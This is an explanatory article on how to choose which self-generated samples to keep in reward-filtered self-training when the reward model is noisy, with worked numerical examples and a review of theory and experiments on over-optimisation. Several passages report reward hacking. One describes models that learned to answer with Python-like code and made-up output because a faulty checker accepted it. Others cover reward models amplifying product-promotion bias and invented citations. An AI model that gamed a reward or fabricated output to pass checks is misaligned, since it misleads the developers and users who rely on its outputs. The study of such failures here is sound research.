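# Choosing which samples to keep in self-training when the reward model is noisy: the best one, the best few, or all above a threshold

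## How reward-filtered self-training works

Reward-filtered self-training improves a language model by training it on a selected part of its own output. The model writes several responses to each of many prompts, and a second model scores each response. A rule then decides which responses to keep, and ordinary fine-tuning on those responses produces the new model. Developers use the method after pre-training (the phase in which a model learns to predict text in general), usually once the model can follow instructions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as very widely used but poorly documented, with no standard recipe even though it appears in the training of many well-known models.

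The selection rule is one of the undocumented parts. A developer can keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, the highest-scoring few, or every response that scores above a cutoff. The scores are often wrong, and each rule lets a different share of the mistakes into the training data. If the scores were always right, the choice would mostly be about how much data to collect.

### One round

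For each prompt, the current model generates N responses, called candidates. Sampling is random, so the candidates differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Lambert gives temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 as common and reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt; too few make the training biased or noisy. A reward model then takes the prompt with each candidate and returns a numerical score. A selection rule keeps some candidates and drops the rest. After repeating this for every prompt, the developer fine-tunes on the kept responses and their prompts, which completes one round.

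The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes two early named versions of this loop, RAFT and ReST, both from 2023. Many developers run several rounds. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, returns to the sampling step with the updated model. The model that generates the responses can differ from the one trained on them. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for physical-world agents, the developers sampled from a version that had already gone through reinforcement learning and used the results to retrain from the clean pre-training checkpoint.

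### Where the scores come from

What the developer wants is true quality, which only costly or independent checks can establish. The score is a cheap stand-in. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and it learns from comparisons: a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. If s(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

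P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' choices probable, by minimising −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)) over the comparisons. If two samples have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. *WebGPT* (2021), a report on a model that answered questions using a web browser, notes that a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring sample about a 73% chance.

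The resulting scores are not fully reliable. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to rank pairs of responses. On validation data, it matched the human choice in 73.23% of summarisation pairs and 69.75% of assistant-dialogue pairs. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among labellers, but a good part of it is probably the model's error. Part of the gap between score and true quality is random error, which follows no pattern across responses, and the rest is systematic error, which varies with some recognisable feature. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that systematic error can arise when the better responses in the comparison data tend to be detailed or polite. Training can then raise the weight of detail and politeness everywhere, including on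 prompts where neither matters.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states in a lemma. So Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, rather than treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

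### The three rules on sixteen responses

Write s_ij for the score of the j-th candidate for prompt i. The rules are then:

- Top-1 selection keeps the candidate with the largest s_ij for each prompt i.
- Top-k selection keeps the k candidates with the largest s_ij for each prompt i.
- Threshold selection keeps every candidate with s_ij > τ, where τ is one cutoff for all prompts.

Here are invented scores for two prompts with eight candidates each, in the order the model generated them. Prompt A is an easy request, and prompt B is a harder one.

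| Candidate | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The table below shows what each rule keeps when k = 3 and τ = 1.0. Lambert also describes the variant in the last row, which pools the samples from all prompts and keeps the K with the highest scores, here K = 6.

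| Rule | Kept from A | Kept from B | Examples | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | all 8 | all 8 | 16 | 0.49 |
| Top-1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.60 |
| Top-3 | 5, 2, 7 | 3, 7, 5 | 6 | 1.30 |
| Threshold, τ = 1.0 | 5, 2, 7, 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Six highest overall | 5, 2, 7, 4, 8 | 3 | 6 | 1.47 |

Top-1 and top-3 each keep a fixed number of examples per prompt, whatever the scores. In this table, the threshold keeps more than twice as many examples as top-1 at nearly the same mean score, but four of its five examples answer prompt A, the easy one. At τ = 1.2, it would keep no examples from prompt B.

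All three rules are in use. *RAFT* (2023) fine-tunes on the highest-scored candidate for each prompt. *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy sector, was trained on the k highest-scored candidates for each prompt. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* drew four candidates per query and kept only candidates that reached a task-dependent cutoff, though its reward came from checking answers and not from a learned model. The code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines two rules by keeping the best of 16 candidates only if its score clears a threshold. With τ = 1.2, this combined rule would keep only one example from the table, candidate 5 for prompt A.

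Adding 1.0 to every score for prompt B would not change the Bradley-Terry training loss. Top-1 would still keep candidate 3, and top-3 would still keep candidates 3, 7 and 5, but the threshold at 1.0 would keep four responses instead of one. Unlike the per-prompt rules, the threshold therefore depends on a per-prompt offset that the reward model's training does not determine.

The evidence suggests that differences in score level between prompts are informative and that a developer should not subtract them out. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used each of six reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, to select the top 30% of a pool of human-rated responses to many prompts. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves the rankings within each prompt unchanged.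 The average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The levels evidently carried information about which prompts had drawn good responses, even in models whose training objective had done nothing to put it there.

### What fine-tuning does with the kept responses

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to make given responses more probable. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) expresses this as minimising the average of −log π(y | x) over the training examples, where π(y | x) is the model's probability of response y to prompt x. For example, a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1, and the natural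 logarithm of that is −2.30. If training raises the last token's probability to 0.5, the response's probability doubles to 0.2 and its log-probability rises to −1.61. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so the total probability of the other responses falls by 0.1.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes filtered fine-tuning as a weighted version of the same objective, in which discarded samples have weight 0. Kept samples ordinarily all have weight 1, so their scores have no effect after selection. Under the threshold rule, candidates 4 and 5 for prompt A get equal weight despite scoring 1.4 and 2.1, while candidate 8, at 0.9, is discarded. A bad response that passes the filter also gets full weight. However, the same paper stresses that this method keeps training stable, because an objective that only raises the probability of good samples has an upper bound.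 Lowering the probability of bad samples has no such limit, because a log-probability can decrease indefinitely.

Developers use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. For a new model π and a reference model π_ref, normally the starting point, it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the new model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and a value of zero means that the model has not changed. If one response in two passes a threshold and the new model reproduces exactly the distribution of passing responses, each passing response becomes twice as likely, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If only one in eight passes, it is log 8, or 2.08 nats. Actual fine-tuning only approximates this, but a stricter rule still pushes the model further. Distance matters because a reward model is most reliable on responses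 like those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives this as a reason why reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Plain filtered fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the selection rule and the amount of training must limit how far the model moves.

### Learning from pairs

Fine-tuning on kept responses ignores the rejected ones. A preference pair uses a rejected response y_l alongside a prompt and a chosen response y_w. Pairs can come from human labellers or be built from scores. For example, candidates 5 and 3 for prompt A would make one.

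Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on such pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

The first ratio measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The loss falls as the first ratio grows relative to the second. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so the bracket is zero and every pair has equal weight. Later, the weight shifts towards pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The loss does not include the score, so DPO treats a pair with a gap of 0.3 the same as a pair with a gap of 2.5. The choice of which two responses to pair therefore matters a lot.

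### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Much of the literature calls all this "rejection sampling", which can mislead a reader who knows the term from statistics. The classical method uses an easier distribution p to draw exact samples from a distribution q that is hard to sample from directly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes drawing y from p and accepting it with probability q(y) / (M p(y)), where M is a constant large enough to keep this ratio at or below 1. This procedure doesn't rank the draws, so it sometimes accepts a mediocre one or rejects a good one.

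In work on language models, "rejection sampling" usually means taking the best of n samples. In 2021, *WebGPT* used the term for generating 4, 16 or 64 answers and returning the highest-scored one, with no further training. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Later work used the same term for fine-tuning on the highest-scored answers.

Liu and colleagues connected the two meanings by applying the classical method to the distribution that best trades off reward against KL divergence. A candidate's chance of acceptance is then exp((s − s_max) / β), where s_max is the highest score available. For prompt A, with their default of β = 0.5, candidate 5 is certain to be accepted, while candidate 2 has a 45% chance, candidate 7 has 37%, candidate 4 has 25%, and candidate 3 has less than 1%. As β shrinks towards zero, only the top candidate is accepted,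 which is best-of-n selection. As β grows, every candidate's chance of acceptance approaches 100%. Liu and colleagues treat β as a measure of trust in the reward model, to be set small only if that model is accurate and robust. On this reading, a developer who trusted the scores completely would choose top-1 selection.

### What a strict rule costs

Few developers have scores they can trust that much. For prompt B, top-1 keeps candidate 3 (score 1.1) and discards candidate 7 (score 0.8). By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 means that a labeller would prefer candidate 3 only 57% of the time. With top-1, the prompt's whole contribution to the training data depends on that small difference. Top-3 keeps both responses but also admits candidate 5, which scored 0.5. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to select responses that are worse than their scores suggest, an effect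 known as the winner's curse.

Stricter selection also leaves less training data. With 10,000 prompts and eight candidates each, top-1 yields 10,000 training examples and top-3 yields 30,000 from the same 80,000 candidates. A high threshold can leave far fewer. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of models that reorder lists of recommended items, the researchers drew eight responses for each of 6,000 prompts and kept at most one, which had to put the correct item first. They kept 1,940 of 48,000 responses, about 4%, and two-thirds of the prompts contributed nothing. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, no checkpoint trained on these examples beat the starting model on development data. A noisy reward model can't explain this, because the check compared each response with a known answer. Nor does the result prove that the small dataset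 was the cause, since a single run of this kind can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content. The filter had changed the content by removing every prompt on which all eight attempts failed, so the training data had no examples of the cases where the model most needed to improve.

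## How errors in the scores bias the samples that are kept

A candidate can score highest out of sixteen because it is good, because the reward model overrated it, or both, so the kept responses are more overrated than the candidates as a whole. If the errors affect good and bad responses alike, they reduce the benefit of selection, but top-1 still gives better examples than top-k. If a small group of bad responses gets very high scores, top-k can give better examples than top-1.

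### The winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate, which wins, is usually too high. The score of the reward model's top-scored candidate is usually too high for the same reason.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. For one prompt, let the true quality q of the candidates follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ_q². The score is s = q + e, where the error e is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_e², and is independent of q. Among candidates with score s, the density of quality q is proportional to

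exp( −(q − μ)² / 2σ_q² − (s − q)² / 2σ_e² ).

As a function of q this is again a Gaussian curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (q − μ) / σ_q² = (s − q) / σ_e², and solving for q gives

E[q | s] = μ + ρ (s − μ), where ρ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

The fraction ρ is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from quality. If a candidate scores 3 points above the mean and ρ is 0.5, its expected quality is 1.5 points above the mean. The formula holds for the candidates kept by any rule that uses only the scores.

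If N = 16, μ = 0 and both variances are 1, then ρ is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The four largest of 16 draws from a standard Gaussian have expected values of 1.766, 1.285, 0.990 and 0.763, which average 1.201.

| Rule | Mean, in standard deviations | Expected score (× 1.414) | Expected true quality (× 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 1.766 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
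| Top-4 | 1.201 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

Both rules lose half of the apparent gain, but top-1 still keeps better samples on average. This remains true with a worse reward model. If the error variance rises to 9, ρ falls to 0.1 and the expected quality falls to 0.56 for top-1 and 0.38 for top-4, but the ratio between them stays at 1.47. Errors of this kind are therefore not, by themselves, a reason to select less strictly. A developer might still prefer top-4 because it yields more training data, but the extra examples will be worse on average.

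The equal-variance case (ρ = 0.5) is fairly realistic. A reward model with this ρ ranks a random pair of responses correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π, or 75%, which is close to the 70 to 73% of pairs on which Liu and colleagues' ranking model matched human choices.

### A few bad responses with very high scores

Suppose that 2% of candidates have a true quality of −2 but score 5, perhaps because they cite sources that don't exist and the reward model gives higher scores to answers with citations. The other 98% behave as before. An ordinary candidate scores above 5 only about once in 5,000 draws, so a bad candidate almost always ranks first if there is one. The chance of at least one bad candidate among N is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 28% for N = 16 and 73% for N = 64.

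For top-1 at N = 16, the expected true quality is therefore

0.724 × 1.25 + 0.276 × (−2) = 0.905 − 0.552 = 0.35.

For top-4, the result depends on how many bad candidates there are. If there is one, the rule keeps it and the three best of the 15 ordinary candidates. Those three have a mean true quality of 0.93, so the four kept responses average (3 × 0.93 − 2) / 4, or about 0.20. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

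| Bad candidates among 16 | Probability | Quality kept by top-1 | Mean quality kept by top-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.4% | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 23.6% | −2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.6% | −2 | −0.49 |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | −2 | −1.25 |
| Weighted average | | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Top-4 now gives the better examples. It keeps every bad response that top-1 keeps and a few more, but bad responses make up only 8% of its data, compared with 28% of the top-1 data.

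Drawing more candidates makes things worse:

| N | Prompts where top-1 keeps a bad response | Mean score, top-1 | True quality, top-1 | True quality, top-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 1.73 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| 16 | 28% | 3.19 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 73% | 4.54 | −1.00 | 0.33 |

At N = 4, top-4 keeps everything, so its −0.04 is the quality of a random candidate. Between N = 16 and N = 64, the mean score of top-1 rises by 1.35 while its true quality falls far below that of a random candidate. This is over-optimisation, and it can't be detected from the scores alone. The quality of top-4 also falls when N goes from 16 to 64. Keeping 4 of 64 keeps the same share of candidates as keeping 1 of 16, and the two give almost the same quality (0.33 and 0.35), so the share kept is what matters here, whatever the value of k.

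A few bad responses are enough to cause the reversal. At N = 16, top-1 and top-4 perform equally well when just over 1% of candidates are of the bad kind. These responses would be hard to detect from ordinary accuracy figures, because adding the 2% lowers the reward model's accuracy on random pairs only from 75% to about 72%.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

These two examples are special cases of the more general question of what a very high score implies about quality. When errors are independent of quality, the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity as x grows for every t > 0, which means that the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Gaussian errors are light-tailed because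 large ones become rare much faster.

In a made-up example, half of the responses are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the score is the quality plus an independent error. A good response scores 5 if its error is 4, and a bad one does if its error is 5. The probability that a response scoring 5 is good therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table compares a Gaussian error distribution with variance 1, a Laplace distribution with density proportional to e^(−|e|), and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution.

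| Error distribution | Good, if score is 3 | Good, if score is 5 | Good, if score is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t | 75% | 68% | 55% |

With Gaussian errors, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so quality becomes the more likely explanation as scores rise. With Laplace errors, each extra point reduces the probability by the same factor, so the evidence for quality stops getting stronger. With Student's t errors, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of the response's quality.

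*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this pattern in general for bounded quality and independent error. Under Gaussian error, the expected quality of the best-of-N response approaches the maximum possible as N grows. Under Laplace error, it levels off between the average quality of an unselected response and the maximum, and under heavy-tailed error it returns to that average.

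Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for threshold selection, so a very high threshold is no safer than a very large N. As the cutoff τ rises without limit, the expected quality of responses that pass returns to the unselected mean if the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. It grows without limit instead if the error has a light enough tail, as Gaussian error does, and quality has a finite mean but no upper bound. The error's tail is light enough if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance of an error above t.

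Both results describe limiting behavior, which may appear only at N far larger than a developer would use. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512. With Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality eventually fell in every setting, but with 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at N = 512. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of reward distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the expected score under best-of-N can grow only as a power of log N. Best-of-N therefore avoids the severe failures possible when a developer trains directly against the reward with a KL penalty.

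The assumption that errors are independent of quality matters more in practice. The 2% example fails because the large errors all belong to bad responses, not because of heavy tails, since no error is larger than about 7. Gui and colleagues study a smoother version, in which the error is Gaussian but its variance depends on quality. A response with an extreme score most likely comes from the quality level with the largest error variance. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than random selection. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

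Evidence on real reward models is mixed but mostly reassuring for moderate N. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed error, though they note that independence seems not to hold in practice. The distribution also can't show whether the top-scoring responses are good.

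Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt with known correctness. In six combinations, all on the same Python programming benchmark, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. With three of the reward models on that benchmark, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses instead of a random one lowered the share of correct answers by 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 percentage points. The scoring format can matter too. On a set of mathematics problems, selection with the Tulu reward model worked well when the model was given the question and answer in the usual format. When it was given only the answers, in a different chat format, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. Removing the question but keeping the usual format caused no clear decline, so the format was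 probably part of the cause.

### What theory predicts as selection becomes stricter

All of these cases fit one formula. Rank the possible responses to a prompt by score, and let Q(u) be the mean true quality at score percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the best-of-n response is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

The weight N u^(N−1) moves towards the top as N grows. At N = 16, half of it lies above the 95.8th percentile, and at N = 64, half lies above the 98.9th. The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect. Gui and colleagues also derive a limit on the effect of a hidden defect. If two reward models give the same Q except in the top fraction δ, their results differ by at most the range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.02, that factor is 28% at N = 16 and 73% at N = 64, as in the worked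 example. For a defect in the top 0.1%, the factor is only 1.6% at N = 16 but 63% at N = 1,000, so a test with a few candidates per prompt can't show that a larger N is safe.

#### One turning point, or several

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as selection becomes stricter, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They assume that true quality is bounded and non-negative, and that the scores have been rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. They also assume that stricter selection shifts probability steadily towards higher scores, as it does in best-of-n. In the 2% example, true quality rises and then falls, with top-1 quality peaking at 0.57 when N = 7.

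The theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose quality is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th score percentiles and above the 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The expected quality of best-of-N is then 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.9999^N. This is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.60 at N = 3, 0.01 at N = 50 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem, in which expected quality V(N) has no more turning points than Q(u), the quality at score percentile u. V(N) is guaranteed to have a single peak if quality rises with score up to some percentile and falls after it. This is plausible for a reward model that is right about most responses and wrong about the top few, but a developer has to check it. Methods that search for a single best N, such as Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune, depend on the curve having one peak.

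#### How fast the harm can grow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n, meaning how far its expected quality falls short of some better comparison model. They measure the reward model by ε², its mean squared error on responses from the unselected model, and assume that true quality and scores lie between 0 and R_max. Once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

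R_max · C · log(R_max / ε) / N + √(N ε²).

C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rare the comparison model's responses are for the model that generates the candidates. If the comparison model always gives a response from the generating model's best 1%, C is 100. The first term falls with N because having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is that good. The second term rises with N because best-of-n can make any response at most N times as likely as before, and so can multiply the mean squared error by at most N. Going from 16 to 64 candidates doubles this term.

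The bound describes a worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that regret grows like √(N ε²), up to logarithmic factors, for some reward models. They also show that even with the best choice of N, the regret of best-of-n can be of order ε^(2/3), while their more cautious method achieves order ε. Best-of-n matches the better rate only under a stronger condition, which limits how much more likely the comparison model can make any single response.

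Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this analysis uses the wrong measures. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but not which response wins. Developers also train reward models on comparisons and often judge language models the same way. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a random response from the original model. They measure error by ε_pw, the share of random response pairs that the reward model orders wrongly, with ties counted as half. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

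The disagreement is largely about how much a terrible response should count. If the bad responses in the 2% example had a true quality of −20 instead of −2, the mean quality of top-1 at N = 16 would drop from 0.35 to −4.6, but its win rate would drop by less than one percentage point, because a loss counts the same however bad the response is. The optimality result is therefore little reassurance to a developer who worries about rare, serious failures. In the original example, top-4 does better than top-1 on both measures, with a win rate of roughly 70% compared with 62%.

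In Sriraman and Block's analysis, best-of-n still deteriorates at large N because their bound contains a term proportional to N · ε_pw. They instead propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top N/M, where M sets how strict the selection is. The bound for this method contains M · ε_pw and a term 1/N, so it gets no worse as N grows. Training on all of the top N/M candidates gives the same mix of responses on average, so the result also applies to top-k selection with k proportional to N. In the 2% example, keeping the top quarter gives a true quality of 0.52 at N = 4, 0.64 at N = 16 and about 0.69 as N becomes very large. If only the best candidate is kept, true quality peaks at N = 7 and then declines.

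The guarantee is little help in choosing M for a typical reward model. If a reward model orders 25% of pairs wrongly, M · ε_pw reaches 1 at M = 4, and regret in win rate can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound is informative only for much more accurate reward models. For others, it shows the direction of the trade-off, and the developer has to find M by experiment.

### Label noise and the N = 16 result

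*AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced a simulator in which language models stand in for human labellers. It used 13 simulated annotators and flipped each label with a probability of 25% to imitate human inconsistency. The researchers also tried other flip rates, trained reward models on the resulting labels, and used the models for best-of-n sampling. Without flipped labels, the win rate kept rising with n. With 25% flipped, it rose until n was around 16 and then fell. This was the lowest flip rate tested that produced a decline; 17.5% did not. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) notes that 25% matches the disagreement seen among real annotators.

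Random error never causes a decline in the Gaussian model, which adds it directly to the scores. *AlpacaFarm* instead added random errors to the labels used to train the reward model, which likely explains the decline it reports. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time and scores similar responses similarly, so random mistakes in the labels can become lasting mistakes about whole kinds of response, especially kinds that are rare in the training data. The experiment did not test this explanation.

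The number 16 is specific to that set-up, which used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 2023 and fairly simple instructions. Later work confirms the pattern but gives no universal limit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports over-optimisation with 25% and 35% label noise. Averaging or otherwise combining several reward models reduced it. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models with 25% label noise, and in some runs true quality peaked and then fell. In a separate simulation, they made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, a well-tuned softer selection method gave 10% higher true quality than best-of-n.

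*AlpacaFarm* also shows that the harm from very strict selection can persist after fine-tuning. Its expert iteration method fine-tunes a model on best-of-n outputs, which is top-1 selection. Pushing the training methods harder, including by raising n for expert iteration, improved the win rate at first and then lowered it, both with human labels and with the noisy simulated ones. Expert iteration worked best at n = 16.

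### What the trained model learns from the errors

A selection error affects only one answer when a developer uses best-of-n to answer users, but if the selected responses become training data, it can affect answers to prompts that were never in the data. Whether it does should depend on what the overrated responses have in common.

With 10,000 prompts in the 2% example, top-1 keeps about 2,760 bad responses. If each is bad in its own way, such as a wrong date or a missed instruction, fine-tuning pushes the model in many unrelated directions, and much of the effect cancels out. If they all contain invented citations, each one makes the model more likely to invent citations. A model that copied its training data perfectly would then do so on about 28% of new prompts, up from 2%. With top-4 data, the figure would be 8%. This is an inference from how fine-tuning works, with perfect copying as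 the limiting case.

Older work on image classifiers gives some support to the idea that random errors average out. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that networks could still reach high accuracy with many random wrong labels, provided they had enough correct ones. The number of correct labels needed rose with the noise, so the errors averaged out only partly.

The most direct comparison of random and systematic error comes from reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on arithmetic problems with an exact answer checker, then added errors to the checker. Wrongly rejecting or accepting answers at random mostly slowed learning, and final performance stayed similar. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong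 answers that had a particular feature was much more harmful. When the checker accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero, and the model had learned to answer with Python-like code followed by a made-up output.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, reports that accuracy in the "python" case fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, while a trigger that worked only half of the time did not take over. The initial rate of wrong acceptances did not predict these outcomes, and the review concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one of the studies it cites, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76%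 without flips.

Random error can still do harm. The same review reports that a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, and that flipping 10% of individual responses lowered another model's performance by 3 to 4.7 points. Random flips are also a poor description of how real checkers fail. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that experiments often redraw the flips on every pass through the data, whereas a real test suite makes the same mistake on the same task each time.

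These results only partly apply to selection and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning samples from the updated model at every step, so a rewarded behavior can grow over hundreds of steps. One round of selection draws all its candidates from the starting model, so it can amplify only behaviors that model already has. Plain fine-tuning also ignores rejected responses. Wrongly rejecting a good response therefore loses only one training example, and another good candidate often takes its place, whereas wrongly keeping a bad response trains the model to produce it.

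*Alignment Tampering* (2026) measures how strongly a learned reward model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies quality. In its preference data, responses with a certain bias, such as promoting a product, also tended to be better written. Labellers chose a biased response over an unbiased one in 36% of samples, and an unbiased response over a biased one in 1.3%. On 1,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the biased response higher 76.9% of the time. Best-of-n sampling amplified all nine biases tested, and fine-tuning against the reward also amplified the bias. Length works in a similar way. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and taking the best of 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of that extra length was probably useful, which makes this kind of error hard to separate from real improvement.

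*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole process. The researchers deliberately built flaws into models, used a separate reward model to select among their responses, and fine-tuned the models on the selected responses. The effect on the flaws depended on the starting model. For a model that had learned to exploit its reward, the flaw weakened in 13 of 20 runs, by 6.2 percentage points on average. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of any effect. The experiment also did not vary the type of scoring error or the strictness of selection. It is therefore still an inference, drawn mainly from reinforcement learning, that random errors largely cancel out in filtered training data while shared errors spread to new prompts.

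## Measuring the reward model's error before choosing a rule

Whether to keep one candidate or several depends largely on whether the highest-scored candidates are better than those just below them. A developer can measure this before training, using a few hundred prompts and independent opinions of some of the responses:

1. Sample N candidates for each prompt from the model to be trained, and score them with the reward model.
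2. Get independent judgements of some candidates, always including the highest-scored ones.
3. Compute the correlation between scores and judgements within each prompt.
4. Plot the average judgement against the score rank.

### Choosing candidates and judges

The test's prompts, temperature and N should match those planned for training. Telling good responses from terrible ones is easier than ranking several similar ones, so a test whose candidates vary widely in quality can overstate a reward model's accuracy. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four fairly similar responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although the scores of the original four had not changed.

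It is less clear that the responses must come from the model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy on benchmark responses may mislead when the model's own outputs differ from them. But Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent advantage to using the model's own responses in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). Accuracy on those responses had a rank correlation of 0.64 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on benchmark responses from various models. They built their ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, so the reward models differed mainly in random noise. If a reward model overrates some habit of the model being trained, a test needs responses that show the habit, and that model's own output is the obvious source.

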